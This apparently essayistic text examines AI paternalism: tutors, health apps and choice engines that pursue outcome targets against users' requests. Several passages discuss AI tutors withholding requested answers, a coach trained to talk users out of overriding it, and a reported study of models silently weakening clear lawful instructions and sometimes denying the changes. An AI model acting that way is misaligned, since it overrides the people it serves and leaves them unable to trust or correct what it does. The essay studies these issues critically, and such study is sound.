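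| A fitness app sets everyone a goal of 10,000 steps a day, which users can change | No, if the setting is easy to find | Not if the developer just needed a starting number | Only if the developer expects users to choose badly |
| A cancer system ranks treatments by survival for a patient who cares more about her hands | Only if the ranking keeps other options from her | Doubtful, if the designers never thought about her judgment | Doubtful, for the same reason |

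The assistant is almost exactly like Shiffrin's friend with the shelves. A developer might argue that it isn't paternalistic under Quong's definition because the user may merely lack information, like the Harvard physics students who didn't realize which class had taught them more. In that case, the developer should give her the information. If she hears it, still wants the answer and still gets only a hint, the developer is relying on a low opinion of her willpower or judgment.

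A fitness app needs a default goal, and one that anyone can change in two taps is mild paternalism at most. How the app responds when someone changes it matters more. If a man recovering from a knee operation lowers his goal to 3,000 steps and the app keeps prompting him to return to 10,000, the developer can no longer say that 10,000 was just a starting point.

Watson is the difficult case because the violinist has a real complaint even though IBM may have had no paternalistic motive. The designers may have used disease-free survival because clinical trials report it, not because they thought patients choose badly. Di Nucci and colleagues worry that developers will prefer whatever they can quantify. They add that IBM's choice of criterion turned a contested view of the purpose of treatment into the default. The choice looks more like carelessness than condescension, but the difference would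 matter little to a patient harmed by it.

Defenders of Watson can reply that it only advised, that the doctor and patient still made the decision, and that doctors can overvalue survival without a computer. The ASCO Post's *Physician-Complementing Artificial Intelligence in Oncology* (2025) observes that expert guidelines already assume people value survival most, although many patients may care more about quality of life or spending less time in hospital. This reply is fair but incomplete. A patient can ask her doctor to defend a recommendation. Di Nucci and colleagues point out that if the doctor answers that Watson ranked the treatment first, the patient has been referred to an authority she can't question.

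McDougall proposes systems that respond to each patient's values and treatment goals. In the violinist's case, such a system would find out roughly what *w* is before ranking the options. It would still aim at an outcome, but the patient would have helped to define it.

### Whether satisfaction targets are any more neutral

Developers of outcome-trained systems can say that everyone who trains a system acts on some view of what is good for users. A developer who trains on ratings has decided that how people feel at the end of a conversation matters more than what happens to them three weeks later.

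Richard Thaler and Cass Sunstein, who popularized the idea of "nudging" people towards better choices, made a similar argument about school cafeterias. The food has to go somewhere on the counter, and its position affects what children eat, so someone may as well arrange it to benefit them. Begon reports a good objection to this. Influencing people may be unavoidable, but a manager doesn't have to do it *for their own good* and could arrange the food to serve some other aim. Similarly, a company may train its assistant on ratings simply because satisfied customers renew their subscriptions. That company isn't being paternalistic, because it isn't acting on any view of its users' good, but its users have little reason to feel reassured by this.

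The two kinds of target also differ in who decides what counts as success. People who give ratings can reward whatever they like, such as brevity, jokes or a finished solution, whereas the developer chooses an outcome target before the user arrives. The difference is smaller in practice, because the model that assigns rewards usually learns from many people's preferences at once, so someone who hates flattery will get the flattery that other people rewarded. Still, ratings at least come from people in the user's position.

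So outcome training usually depends on the developer's view of the good, and training on ratings doesn't entirely avoid that problem. But the premise is false when the user chose the outcome. The man teaching himself Italian wants to follow conversations, so a developer who trains a tutor to help him do that is acting on the man's view of the good.

### When the target and the request conflict

In some outcome-trained systems, a user's request never conflicts with the system's target. Oralytics takes no requests about brushing, and patients can ignore its prompts. The fully automated diabetes app in the JAMA trial also received few requests it could refuse. The premise that the system disobeys the user hardly applies to such apps, and the worry is about their influence on users.

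The objection applies much better to systems that people instruct in words. If giving the answer lowers a student's later score, a tutor trained only on that score will learn to give the answer less often, however clearly the student asks for it. EDUARDO's developers went further and penalized giving away the solution. Developers can add an exception for explicit requests, but they have to do so deliberately, because the score doesn't reward obedience for its own sake. The conflict can also be hard to notice, since a tutor can answer a slightly easier question than the one the student asked, or bury the answer in so many steps that the student gives up looking for it.

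Suppose the tutor openly declines to give a user a finished solution. Many people will say that this is not interference. A café that doesn't sell alcohol isn't restricting anyone's liberty, and the user can open another assistant in seconds. This reply often works on Dworkin's definition, since it is hard to see what right the user has to one particular company's help.

The reply is weaker when she has fewer alternatives. An employee, for example, may be allowed to use only the assistant her company has approved. A customer who paid for an assistant advertised as answering any question also has some claim to an answer. The reply fails entirely if the assistant pretends it can't solve the problem, because that is a lie for her benefit, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats as wrong unless something outweighs it.

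Cholbi argues that the difference between acting and declining to act doesn't matter here anyway. Someone who withholds information for your benefit has worked out what you would do with and without it, and has arranged for you to do what she prefers. She is managing your choices as much as if she had stepped in. This seems right about a tutor that withholds a solution because of how the student would use it. Withholding may still be less bad than stepping in, because the student knows what she hasn't been given and can look for it elsewhere.

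A developer might give a different reason for the refusal. Shiffrin defends courts that decline to enforce grossly unfair contracts by arguing that the state may not want to take part in exploitation, whatever it thinks of the weaker party's competence. A company could similarly refuse to write university essays because it doesn't want to help people cheat. That is a respectable reason, but a developer can't give it if its tutor withholds answers because training rewarded the tutor for the student's own learning gain. As Begon notes in discussing Peter de Marneffe's criticism of Shiffrin, a policy with a good non-paternalist justification can still be paternalist if something else actually motivated it.

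### What using an app consents to

The better defence is consent. If a student is told that a tutor will hold back answers and signs up for it, the tutor is carrying out her decision when it holds them back. Cholbi agrees that consent removes the charge of paternalism, even if the helper still believes they know best.

Kühler argues by analogy that agreeing to use a health app doesn't mean consenting to every way it influences you. You might generally welcome a friend's suggestions but still object if you discovered he had been hiding worthwhile options from you because he thought they would do you no good. The argument is persuasive about the missing recipes, because people can't consent to something they don't know is happening. It is less persuasive about ordinary reminders, which anyone who installs an exercise app can reasonably expect.

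Cholbi endorses George Tsai's point that even honest persuasion can go wrong if it leaves the other person no room to think, for example when someone piles up good reasons while pressing for a quick answer. Cholbi also thinks that an offer can be paternalistic. If you pay someone to do what is good for him because you doubt that he would see the point himself, you have given him a reason unrelated to why it is good for him. On that view, Oralytics's gifts for patients would be paternalistic if its designers chose them because they doubted that people would respond to the facts about plaque. The paternalism would seem mild, and the benefit to patients' teeth could easily justify it.

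### Whether the app itself can be the paternalist

Kühler argues that the paternalist in these cases may be the AI system and not the people who built it. The argument uses an adjusted version of Dworkin's definition of paternalism. An app has no intentions, but it behaves in a goal-directed way. It has no idea of what is good for anyone, but it behaves as if it did, because it compares the user's data with a pattern that its programmers defined as healthy. It can influence the user's decisions and, if it controls other devices, limit what she can do. Kühler compares this to parents telling an older child to look after a younger one. The parents may be ultimately responsible, but the older child is also bossing the younger one about.

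The comparison is strongest under Dworkin's definition and weakest under definitions based on motives. Oralytics's algorithm estimates how much a prompt will increase brushing, and that estimate is not an opinion about the patient's competence. Cholbi allows that paternalism, like cruelty, can be unintentional, which gives Kühler some support. But even unintentional cruelty normally involves someone who could have noticed what they were doing.

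Calling the app a paternalist shouldn't excuse its developer. Kühler doesn't suggest that it does, and accepts that an app can't justify the idea of health its programmers gave it. Somebody has to be able to explain why the goal is 10,000 steps, or survival, and only people can answer for that choice. So it seems more useful to say that the app can carry out paternalism in ways its developers never planned, and that the developers are responsible for it, much as the parents are responsible for leaving a bossy ten-year-old in charge.

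Kühler also observes that such an app can't tell whether a user values health for its own sake or as a means to other things, because health is its only goal. That was reasonable in 2021, but a coach built on a current language model can ask a user why she wants to lose weight, and can understand when she says she wants to keep up with her grandchildren. If its reward still depends only on weight loss, however, it has no incentive to use her answer for anything except motivating her.

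### Do people know their own good best?

Mill's *On Liberty* (1859) gives two main arguments, easily confused, for the premise that paternalism towards adults is wrong. The first is that each of us knows our own circumstances and feelings far better than anyone else can, so outsiders who interfere have to rely on what Mill called "general presumptions", which may be false or may not fit the case. The second is that choosing for oneself has value. Mill wrote that a person's way of arranging his life is best "because it is his own mode", not because it is the best in itself.

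Dworkin's older essay, also called *Paternalism* (1972), separates these arguments. If freedom is valuable because it usually leads to better results, Mill can justify only a presumption against interference, since interference will sometimes lead to better ones. Dworkin thinks even the argument from the value of free choice leaves room for some paternalism.

The evidence on learning only partly weakens Mill's claim about knowledge. The Harvard students misjudged how well the teaching worked, but nobody has shown that they were wrong to want to learn physics, or that a student who didn't care about physics would be wrong not to. People may still be the best judges of their own goals even when they misjudge how well a method serves them.

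In *Against Autonomy*, Conly (2013) argues that people's mistakes are serious enough to justify outright coercion. People reason so badly, and so often, that their decisions regularly defeat their own goals, so a government can sometimes serve those goals better by preventing people from acting on their decisions. Conly's standard example is smoking. The argument justifies interfering with people's means, not their ends, and only if the thing prevented really conflicts with their long-term aims, the measure works, its benefits exceed its costs, and no more efficient measure is available.

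Those conditions make a good test for a tutor that withholds answers. A randomized trial can show whether withholding works. But copying solutions conflicts with the long-term aims of a student who wants to become an engineer, and not with those of a student who will never use statistics. A warning the student can dismiss may also do nearly as well as a refusal, in which case even Conly would seem to favour the warning.

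Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman defend something close to Mill's claim about knowledge in *The Knowledge Problem of New Paternalism* (2009) and later in *Escaping Paternalism* (2020). They accept, for the sake of argument, that people make systematic mistakes by their own standards. But they argue that to correct a mistake, a planner needs to know what each person really prefers, how large the mistake is, how it interacts with other mistakes, and what the person is already doing about it. Planners seldom know these things, so their corrections can leave people further from what they want.

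The last item causes more trouble than one might expect. Suppose a man wants to eat 2,000 calories a day and knows that he usually undercounts by 300, so he stops when his count reaches 1,700. A diet app has learned that people undercount by about 300, so it lowers his limit from 2,000 to 1,700 without telling him. He makes his usual allowance, stops at a count of 1,400, and actually eats 1,700. The app's estimate of his error was right, but the lower limit made him worse off because he had already corrected for the error.

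Outcome training addresses some of this. A developer doesn't need a theory of anyone's biases if a trial shows which version of the app gets people closer to the result, and an app that measured what the man really ate would detect that he was eating too little. Such data are much less useful for working out what he really prefers. If he has a biscuit at ten at night, the record doesn't show whether it was a lapse or the part of the day he was looking forward to.

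### Whether the insult survives good evidence

Someone might grant that the developer knows better and still feel insulted. Quong argues that paternalism is wrong because treating an adult as unable to pursue her own good gives her a lower status than your own.

Philosophers have raised two objections to this. David Enoch, as Begon reports, argues that believing what the evidence supports is not disrespectful, even when the evidence suggests that someone will choose badly. The wrong lies in acting on the belief, because her autonomy gives us a reason to disregard it when we decide what to do. De Marneffe points out that governments substitute their judgment for ours all the time, for example when they set speed limits. Few of us feel that seat belt laws threaten our standing as adults, because we all make mistakes and being told so is not much of an insult.

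Both objections seem right, and they suggest that the presumption against paternalism varies a good deal in strength. It is stronger against a cancer system that never mentions treatment B than against a hint that delays an answer by a minute, which is closer to a seat belt than to a forced operation.

*Paternalism at a Distance* (2024) argues that the state has an advantage over private individuals as a paternalist, because a general law doesn't single anybody out. There is less risk of stigma, and no awkward relationship between the person who interferes and the person interfered with. A seat-belt law doesn't imply that I in particular drive badly. An app that has tracked my weak moments for six months and times its messages accordingly is much more like an interfering relative. Personalization is the natural way to meet Rizzo and Whitman's complaint that planners don't know enough about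 individuals. It reduces the risk of misjudging what is good for someone, but it may also make the interference feel more insulting.

### What is good for someone and what anyone may impose

Objective-list theories do not lead straight to paternalism, though critics often suspect they do. Even if knowledge is good for the statistics student whether or not she wants it, a further premise is needed to conclude that someone ought to see that she gets it. Arneson (1998), in *Paternalism*, states the case for paternalism as the thought that if we can prevent people from harming themselves, we have no reason not to. Liberals can reject that thought in two ways without saying anything about what is good for people. They can argue that permitting paternalism does more harm than good in the long run, or that people have a right of autonomy which paternalism violates even when it works.

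A belief about what is good for people therefore doesn't entail a belief about whether anyone may interfere with their choices. Someone can believe that poetry is better for you than television, and also that nobody may interfere with your viewing, even by hiding the remote control. Conversely, a hedonist who cared only about pleasure and recognized no rights could be a ruthless paternalist, forcing people to quit smoking to spare them the pain of lung disease.

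Some items on the list are also hard to impose. In *The Morality of Freedom* (1986), Joseph Raz holds that how well a person's life goes depends largely on her success in worthwhile goals that she has willingly taken up. Nobody can force that on her, because a goal she pursues under pressure isn't willingly hers. Raz objects less to paternalism about things everyone regards as mere means, such as the safety of tools, since safer tools help people do what they were already trying to do. Thomas Hurka, in *Perfectionism* (1993), counts autonomy among the human excellences and doubts that coercion is a good way to produce the others, since people forced to do something worthwhile may do it for the wrong reasons and get little from it.

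These arguments give less protection to the statistics student than to a reluctant poet. A tutor can get her to understand regression even if she doesn't embrace that goal, and if understanding is on the list of objective goods, she has gained something. Blood pressure tablets are an even clearer case, because they work just as well for people who resent taking them. An objective-list theorist who wants to forbid imposing such goods will have to rely on rights or the value of autonomy.

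Suppose autonomy is one good among others, and a tutor adds five units of knowledge to a student's life but takes away three units of autonomy by overruling her. She gains only two units overall. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy explains, whether paternalistic treatment leaves someone better off is then not a purely empirical question, because the answer depends partly on how much weight being overruled should get. But the student still gains overall, so counting autonomy as one good among others makes paternalism harder to justify without ruling it out, as Hurka accepts.

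It can even provide a new argument for paternalism. Mill refused to let people sell themselves into slavery, and a common reading is that he did so to preserve their freedom. A tutor that withholds answers can claim, with some justification, to be sacrificing a little of the student's autonomy now so that she can manage without a tutor next year. This is a stronger defence than any appeal to knowledge for its own sake, because most students want independence. But it depends on the tutor producing that independence, and training on today's test may not do so. EDUARDO, for example, never set its student independent work.

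People who think autonomy should do more than add weight can follow Daniel Groll, whose account Begon also describes. Groll distinguishes between giving a patient's refusal heavy weight when working out what is good for him and treating it as settling the matter. A competent patient would resent a doctor who merely weighed his refusal, even if the doctor ended up respecting it. Developers face a closely similar choice when they write rewards. If a system loses 0.3 for ignoring a request, it will ignore the request whenever doing so improves the outcome by more than that, so the user's wishes are one consideration among others. A rule that the system must comply, whatever the effect on the reward, treats the user's request as settling the matter, which is how Groll thinks a competent adult's will should be treated.

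Peter Railton's *Facts and Values* (1986) starts instead from a theory of well-being, on which something can be good for a person only if she would find it at least somewhat compelling or attractive when rational and aware. Railton thinks denying this would leave us with "an intolerably alienated conception of someone's good". On this view, if the statistics student would stay indifferent to regression however well she understood it, a tutor that teaches it to her gives her no benefit to weigh against the annoyance.

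Railton's demand is attractive as a check on developers, but it is a loose one. It asks what a person would find compelling under better conditions, not what she wants now, so a confident developer can always say that she would see the value of statistics if she knew more. Showing that something would benefit her also doesn't show that the developer has permission to promote it, since she might come to love the subject and still be entitled to be left alone.

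### Choice engines

Cass Sunstein thinks AI can avoid most of this conflict. *Choice engines and paternalistic AI* (Sunstein, 2024) describes systems that help consumers choose products while correcting for missing information and predictable errors. These errors matter because they harm people's future selves, and economists call such harms internalities. A choice engine might show a car buyer what fuel will cost her over ten years if she tends to look only at the purchase price. Because people care about different things, Sunstein wants the engines to be highly personalized and to leave people free to choose otherwise.

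Sunstein (2026), in *Liberal AI*, presents this as consistent with Mill and with the economist Friedrich Hayek, both of whom based much of their case for freedom on the limits of what outsiders know. An engine that knows a consumer well avoids the crude presumptions that worried Mill, and it leaves every option open. Sunstein also acknowledges serious risks. Companies could use such engines to exploit people's weaknesses, the engines might manipulate or deceive, and AI may have biases of its own, so he wants legal safeguards. (Sunstein (2024), in *Brave New World?*, adds that engines might nudge or even require people to take account of the costs they impose on others. That may or may not be a good idea, but it isn't paternalism.)

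Of the four premises, Sunstein mainly denies that the engine follows its own target when a user wants something else, because she can always decline its advice. If the engine also corrects only her means, not her goals, it is about as mild as paternalism can be. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy doubts that many nudges are paternalistic at all, since a warning label, for example, takes nothing away from anyone.

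The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge*, an essay by Brendan McCord, replies that the greatest danger of a choice engine is that it works. Mill also argued that our powers of judgment, like muscles, improve only with use. A person who follows the engine's advice on cars, insurance, medical treatment and jobs for ten years may do better on each decision but gradually lose the ability to make any of them alone. She can still opt out, but she can no longer judge well when she should. A better engine gives her more reason to defer to it, so she gets less practice.

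The worry is plausible, but the evidence for it is indirect. McCord cites the Turkish students who did worse in mathematics after practising with GPT Base, and a 2025 experiment in which experienced programmers worked more slowly with AI tools but believed they were working faster. The Turkish result shows that people can fail to learn a skill that software performs for them. The programmers had a different problem, which was misjudging their own speed. Neither study measured anyone's ability to decide what is worth wanting. A researcher could test the claim directly by giving some people a choice engine for a year, taking it away, and comparing their decisions with those of people who never had one.

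The argument from practice also creates a problem for opponents of outcome targets. An assistant that does whatever a student asks respects her wishes but gives her no practice in judgment or mathematics. A tutor that makes her work out the next step gives her the practice that Mill thought people need, even though it is more paternalistic. If the main objection to steering is that it weakens people's powers, that objection also applies to obedient assistants, perhaps more strongly. A developer could even make unaided judgment the outcome target.

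McCord's other objection is harder to answer. Sunstein's engines are supposed to guide people towards what they would choose with adequate information and without bias, so somebody has to define that ideal chooser. McCord imagines a man who eats sensibly all day and overeats at ten at night. The engine treats the evening as the mistake. But he might think his daytime discipline is what allows him to indulge in the evening. After a few years of gentle steering he might come to agree with the engine, which would then count his agreement as a success. He would probably give different answers at breakfast and at ten at night, and the developer can't determine which to train on from data about his eating.

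## Who sets the goal: consent, opting in and overriding the system

If a user's opinions about what he should eat differ between breakfast and ten at night, and his eating doesn't show which the system should follow, the developer can ask him. If he sets the goal himself, much of the paternalism objection no longer applies. But he has to choose at a particular time, from options someone else has written, and he may later want to reverse his choice.

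### Concierge, collaborator or coach

Anderson and colleagues want AI companies to offer a well-being mode that users would have to switch on, with the ordinary assistant left as it is. Users would also pick a role for the assistant. A concierge does what users ask, a collaborator thinks the problem through with them, and a coach challenges them when it matters.

A student who picks the concierge gets her worked solution. If she picks the coach and asks for the solution, the coach may object, but it must give a brief reason based on the evidence or her stated goals, without moralizing. She can then overrule it, change her goal or switch roles.

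The coach would also look for patterns across conversations. Anderson and colleagues describe someone who keeps asking for reassurance about ambiguous romantic signals. Each comforting answer may be reasonable, but after weeks of them the person can still be putting off an honest look at the situation. The coach could point out the pattern and ask whether the person wants a different mode. It would suggest outside help only in more serious cases.

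A student can dispute the coach's objections when it gives its reasons. If it says that she wanted to pass the June exam without help, she can answer that she has dropped the course. The user of Kühler's recipe app can't do this, because she doesn't know that any recipes are missing. However, the reason a coach gives may not explain its behaviour. If withholding answers raised scores in training, the coach will withhold them, and it may mention the exam only because that keeps students working. Anderson and colleagues therefore also want companies to disclose what they train each mode to achieve.

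They defend the proposal by comparing the coach to a therapist, a mentor, and a parent who refuses a child's requests for candy. The therapist comparison is good because an adult chooses her therapist and can stop going. A child can't dismiss a parent, so the candy example supports much stronger authority than they propose.

### Defaults, labels and having to choose

Anderson and colleagues admit that letting people opt in does not remove all paternalism, since defaults, labels and interface design can still steer them. Madrian and Shea showed in 2001 how strong defaults can be: 86% of new employees at a large American company joined its pension plan when enrolled automatically, compared with fewer than half of those hired the year before. Many people who would have liked a well-being mode will never try it if it is off by default, but turning it on by default will give many people coaching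 they did not ask for.

The roles' names also influence which one users choose, because "coach" sounds more admirable than "concierge". A company could measure this by showing different names to randomly chosen users. If 60% pick the challenging role under one name and 30% under another, at least three in ten users are choosing partly on the name. Anderson and colleagues say that companies should audit these design choices, and this test would be an easy first step.

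A company could also drop the default and make everyone choose. But *Requiring Active Choosing is a Form of Paternalism* (Sunstein, 2014) points out that some people would rather not choose. They may be busy, know too little, find the question unpleasant or not want to be responsible if things go badly. A company that makes them choose because choosing is good for them is overriding their wishes for their own benefit. Companies rarely punish people for not choosing, but they often require a choice before people can use a product, as a tutor would if it didn't open until the student picked a role.

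Sunstein prefers to ask people whether they want to choose or have the default. He concedes that even this imposes a question on people who didn't want one. The imposition is real but small when the question takes five seconds and affects a year of tutoring, though it would be larger if the tutor asked at the start of every session. A more serious problem is that a new user doesn't know what it's like to have a coach that argues with her, so a developer would learn more by letting her try each role for a week before asking.

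### The night before the deadline

Suppose the student picked the coach in September and told it not to give her answers even if she begged. One night in March, with homework due the next morning, she begs for them. The coach must go against either her earlier instruction or her current request.

The argument for following her September choice is that she foresaw this situation and gave the instruction only to deal with it. She was rested at the time and thinking about the whole year. A coach that gave way whenever she asked would also hardly differ from a concierge.

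In Parfit's *Reasons and Persons*, a young Russian socialist who will inherit large estates in several years binds himself in this way. He expects to lose his ideals, so he signs a document that will give the land to the peasants and that only his wife can revoke. He makes her promise not to revoke it, even if he asks her to. In middle age, he does ask. She may reasonably think that she made her promise to the young man and that the older one can't release her from it.

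One reason to favour the March choice is that the student is the one who has to stay up tonight and face her teacher tomorrow. She also knows things she couldn't have known in September, such as that three assignments would be due on the same day and that she has already mastered the material in this one. And unlike the Russian, she hasn't lost her ideals, because she still wants to pass the exam even though she also wants to go to bed.

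A wish can be temporary without being a mistake. In a small 1984 study, Christensen-Szalanski asked pregnant women about pain relief. They tended to want to avoid anaesthesia a month before the birth and in early labour, to want it during active labour, and to want to avoid it again a month afterwards. Few people think a doctor should refuse anaesthesia to a woman in severe pain, even if she wanted to avoid it earlier and will feel that way again next month.

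Psychiatry offers a better case for holding people to an earlier choice. Gergel and colleagues reported in 2021 that 82% of 565 people with bipolar disorder in the United Kingdom supported directives in which patients ask in advance for treatment they may refuse when ill. Most supporters gave the reason that the illness distorts their thinking. But a tired student still understands what she is asking for and how it may harm her, so this justification doesn't apply to her.

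Evidence on whether binding oneself works is mixed. Ariely and Wertenbroch (2002) found in a proofreading experiment that students who set their own binding deadlines caught more errors than students with only a final deadline, but fewer than students given evenly spaced deadlines. Bisin and Hyndman (2020) found in a field experiment that students wanted to set themselves deadlines but didn't complete more tasks as a result. Giné, Karlan and Zinman (2010) offered smokers in the Philippines a savings account whose balance they would lose if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11% accepted, though people who received the offer were about 3 percentage points more likely to pass. A coach that users can't overrule may likewise attract few people and help some of them.

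A developer can let the student overrule the coach immediately, after a wait, or not at all. Which is best depends on how many of her requests are lapses that she will regret. Suppose she demands an answer ten times in a term. Giving in to a lapse costs her 1 unit, and refusing a request she had good reason to make costs 3. A fifteen-minute wait is enough for half the lapses to pass, and costs her 0.5 units when she had a good reason. These are the total costs, on invented figures:

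| Lapses among the ten requests | Immediate override | Fifteen-minute wait | No override |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 9 | 5 | 3 |
| 6 | 6 | 5 | 12 |
| 2 | 2 | 5 | 24 |

The loss from the wait is 5 units in every row because, on these figures, it averages half a unit per request whether or not the request is a lapse. The wait therefore limits the possible loss when a developer doesn't know how often the student has good reasons. Refusing every request is best only if nearly all of them are lapses, and it can lead to large losses if they aren't.

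The right length of wait depends on the task. If the homework is due at eight in the morning, a twelve-hour wait amounts to a refusal. Someone who wants to lower a weight-loss goal has no such deadline, so waiting a day would do little harm and would give them time to get over a bad evening.

For adults, an immediate override or a short wait seems right in most cases. A student whose coach refuses her completely can open another assistant, so the refusal may only lose a user. The coach can still give her September instruction some weight by reminding her of it and, a few days later, asking whether she was glad to have the answer and wants the same rule next time.

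### An override that survives training

Training can weaken students' ability to override an AI coach, even if the rules let them do so freely. Suppose a developer trains the coach to raise students' later unaided scores. Overruling the coach will usually lower those scores, so it will learn to talk students out of overruling it.

The developer could instead give every overruled session a fixed reward of, say, 0.2. The coach would then still get a higher reward by dissuading a student from overruling it if she would gain 0.4 without doing so. But with a struggling student who would gain only 0.05, it would get a higher reward by annoying her until she overruled it. No fixed reward removes both incentives, because students differ in how much they stand to gain. It is more reliable to give students a button that takes effect before the coach can argue, and to check regularly which students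 press it and what happened just before.

A user also can't overrule a decision she doesn't know about. In *I Know Better Than You*, AlShikh (2026) gave fifteen models 145 clear and lawful business instructions, such as drafting payment terms the parties had already negotiated, and counted how often each model weakened or changed the instruction without telling the user. Two Anthropic models, Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, did this in 42.8% and 29.7% of cases respectively, while the other thirteen averaged 5.8%. In healthcare operations, the figures were 65.4% for the two Claude models together and 5.9% for the rest.

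AlShikh then challenged Claude on 65 of its changes over four turns of conversation. In 75.4% of these cases, Claude admitted that it had substituted its own judgment. In another 20%, it deflected, denied the change or kept its caveats.

AlShikh co-founded Writer, which sells its own AI models to businesses, so it would be useful for independent researchers to repeat the study, especially the decisions about what counted as a silent change. The study also doesn't show why the models behaved this way, and it gives no reason to blame training on outcomes. But it shows that current models can depart from clear instructions without telling the user. If a coach did this, the override would be useless, because the student would think she had received what she asked for.

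### Offering an ability instead of a result

A developer who hopes to avoid judging how people should live might aim only at what people are able to do. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum distinguishes capabilities, which are what a person has a real opportunity to do or be, from functionings, which are what the person actually does or is. Someone fasting and someone starving both go without food, but only the one fasting could eat. In *Women and Human Development* (2000), Nussbaum argues that governments should generally aim to secure capabilities for adults and let each person decide how to use them.

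Applied to AI systems, the distinction would change some targets a good deal.

| System | Functioning as the target | Capability as the target |
|---|---|---|
| Maths tutor | The student does ten problems a day | She can solve a new problem unaided when asked |
| Fitness app | The user walks 10,000 steps a day | He can walk five kilometres comfortably |
| Medication app | The patient takes 30 doses out of 30 | She understands what the tablets do, can get them, and remembers them if she wants to take them |

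Tutors would change the least. A test already measures what a student can do when she tries, and a tutor trained on test scores gets no reward for making her use algebra later in life. A fitness app would change more, because once a man could walk five kilometres, it would get no reward for prompting him to walk if he spent the week reading. An app with a step target would keep prompting him. The woman whose tablets make her dizzy could stop taking them without the system counting that as a failure.

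Capabilities are harder to measure, because someone who never walks may be unable to or may not want to. Many abilities disappear without use. If the man spends a year reading instead of walking, he may no longer be able to walk five kilometres, so an app meant to preserve that ability has to get him walking.

Nussbaum allows exceptions of roughly this kind, and says that the more important a functioning is for other capabilities, the stronger the case for promoting it directly. In *Capability Paternalism* (2014), Rutger Claassen finds five categories of such exceptions and argues that some may grow too broad to count as exceptions. This risk seems especially high for health, because almost every healthy habit protects some future ability.

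Ian Carter raises a different difficulty in *Is the Capability Approach Paternalist?* (2014). Somebody has to choose which capabilities matter. If being able to do something is valuable only because doing it is valuable, that choice still depends on a view of how people should live. Carter argues that the approach would lose every trace of paternalism only if it also valued freedom as such, whatever people use it for. But valuing freedom as such doesn't help the developer of an AI tutor much, because it gives no reason to teach one skill rather than another.

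Any paternalism that remains is mild if the ability takes little time or effort to acquire, because people can ignore abilities they don't want. But the student in the compulsory statistics course may spend forty hours gaining one she doesn't want. A capability target leaves her free never to use statistics, but that doesn't make up for the time she spent, because she wasn't going to use statistics anyway.

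### Agreeing afterwards

Perhaps what matters is whether she is eventually glad that she learned statistics. Ronald Dworkin (not Gerald Dworkin) held that nothing makes a person's life better unless the person endorses it. *Sovereign Virtue* (2000) gives the example of a misanthrope whose life is not much better for being loved by many people, because he thinks their love is worthless.

Railton's looser requirement lets a developer guess what the student would come to value, but Dworkin's view requires her actual agreement. On Dworkin's view, the tutor has not improved her life by teaching her regression if she never comes to see any value in it.

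The requirement restricts health apps less. A man may resent his blood pressure tablets for twenty years, but if they prevent a stroke, they protect other things he does endorse, such as his job and his weekends with his grandchildren.

But a system can produce the endorsement that is supposed to justify it, as with McCord's late-night eater. Dworkin saw this problem with threats, and argued that a conversion doesn't count if the method used weakened the person's ability to reflect on whether the change was good. This test rules out making people feel guilty until they agree. It is harder to apply to years of polite steering, and it can't rule out every influence on what people value, since good teachers also bring their students to care about things.

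Dworkin allowed some compulsion where people are likely to endorse it later and lose little if they don't. Children made to practise an instrument, for example, often come to approve of having been made to, and those who never do have lost a little free time.

A developer could test whether users' approval is good evidence for coaching by randomly giving willing adults either a coach or a concierge for six months and then asking which was better. If 80% of each group preferred the one they got, they would mostly be approving of what they were used to, and the developer couldn't cite the coached group's approval as evidence for coaching. If most people in both groups preferred the coach, their preference would be much better evidence.

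People should also know what they are approving of. Cheng, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs as Oracles*, analysed 140,000 prompts that 52 people donated from their conversations with AI. The participants were often unaware of how much they used it as an authority on subjective personal questions, and were dissatisfied when they saw the analysis. The group was small, and people willing to donate their conversations may be unusual. Still, a coach could show users a similar analysis of their own use before asking whether they wanted to continue. The developer should not use their answers as a reward in training, because a coach rewarded for approval will learn to obtain it, much as one trained on ratings learns to flatter.

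### When someone else chooses

These proposals assume that the user is an adult who chose the system. But many users of AI tutors and health apps are children, or adults whose school, employer or insurer chose the system for them.

Children can't give the kind of consent that would remove the paternalism objection, but the objection is also weaker in their case. Nussbaum accepts that adults may require children to do certain things, such as go to school, so that they will have capabilities later. Joel Feinberg argued in 1980 that children have a right to an open future, meaning that adults should not close off choices the child will want to make as an adult. That is a good reason to insist on reading and arithmetic, which most adults use, but a weaker reason to insist on the eighth week of trigonometry.

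A school can therefore reasonably disable the concierge for nine-year-olds and give the override to their teacher. It should give seventeen-year-olds more say, since they will soon have to manage without the school. Even a young child's protest is worth passing on to the teacher, who may know whether the child is avoiding work or is too confused to continue, which a tutor can't reliably tell.

Schools also have reasons that aren't paternalistic. A teacher who sets homework to find out what the class understands needs pupils to do it themselves, and giving one pupil the answers is unfair to the others. The same reasons apply to universities, even though their students are adults.

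An employer's goals may have little to do with the user's good. American rules let employers tie rewards worth up to 30% of the cost of health cover to targets such as weight or blood pressure, as long as people who can't meet the target have a reasonable alternative. If cover costs $9,000 a year, the reward can be as much as $2,700. An employee who starts using an AI weight-loss coach with that money at stake has not opted in as freely as someone who downloaded it without such an incentive.

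The benefits may not justify that pressure. Song and Baicker (2019) randomly chose which of a large American warehouse retailer's 160 sites, with nearly 33,000 employees in total, would offer a wellness programme. After eighteen months, employees at the sites with the programme were more likely to report exercising regularly and managing their weight. There were no significant differences in clinical measures such as blood pressure, in health spending or in absence from work.

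A life insurer profits when its customers live longer, which most of them also want, but a health insurer profits when its customers' care costs less. An app trained to reduce next year's costs could do that by discouraging people from seeing a doctor. It would be using costs as a proxy for health, as did the algorithm that Obermeyer and colleagues examined. Because the insurer would be acting for its own benefit, this wouldn't be paternalism, but the customer would have more reason to object to it.

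When a third party buys the system, users should at least know what its goal is and who set it. The buyer also shouldn't see which users overrode the system. An employee may be legally free to ignore a weight-loss app but still follow it if her manager gets a monthly list of employees who didn't.

### What developers now say

In October 2026, OpenAI revised its Model Spec, which publicly describes how it wants its models to behave. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* says that as models act more in the world, they need to "go beyond just interpreting the specific instructions they receive". The Spec now has five core values, with faithfulness to human intent as the foundation. Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) summarizes two of the others. Human agency means strengthening people's ability to understand, choose and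 act for themselves. Care includes considering the circumstances of everyone affected and doing reliable work.

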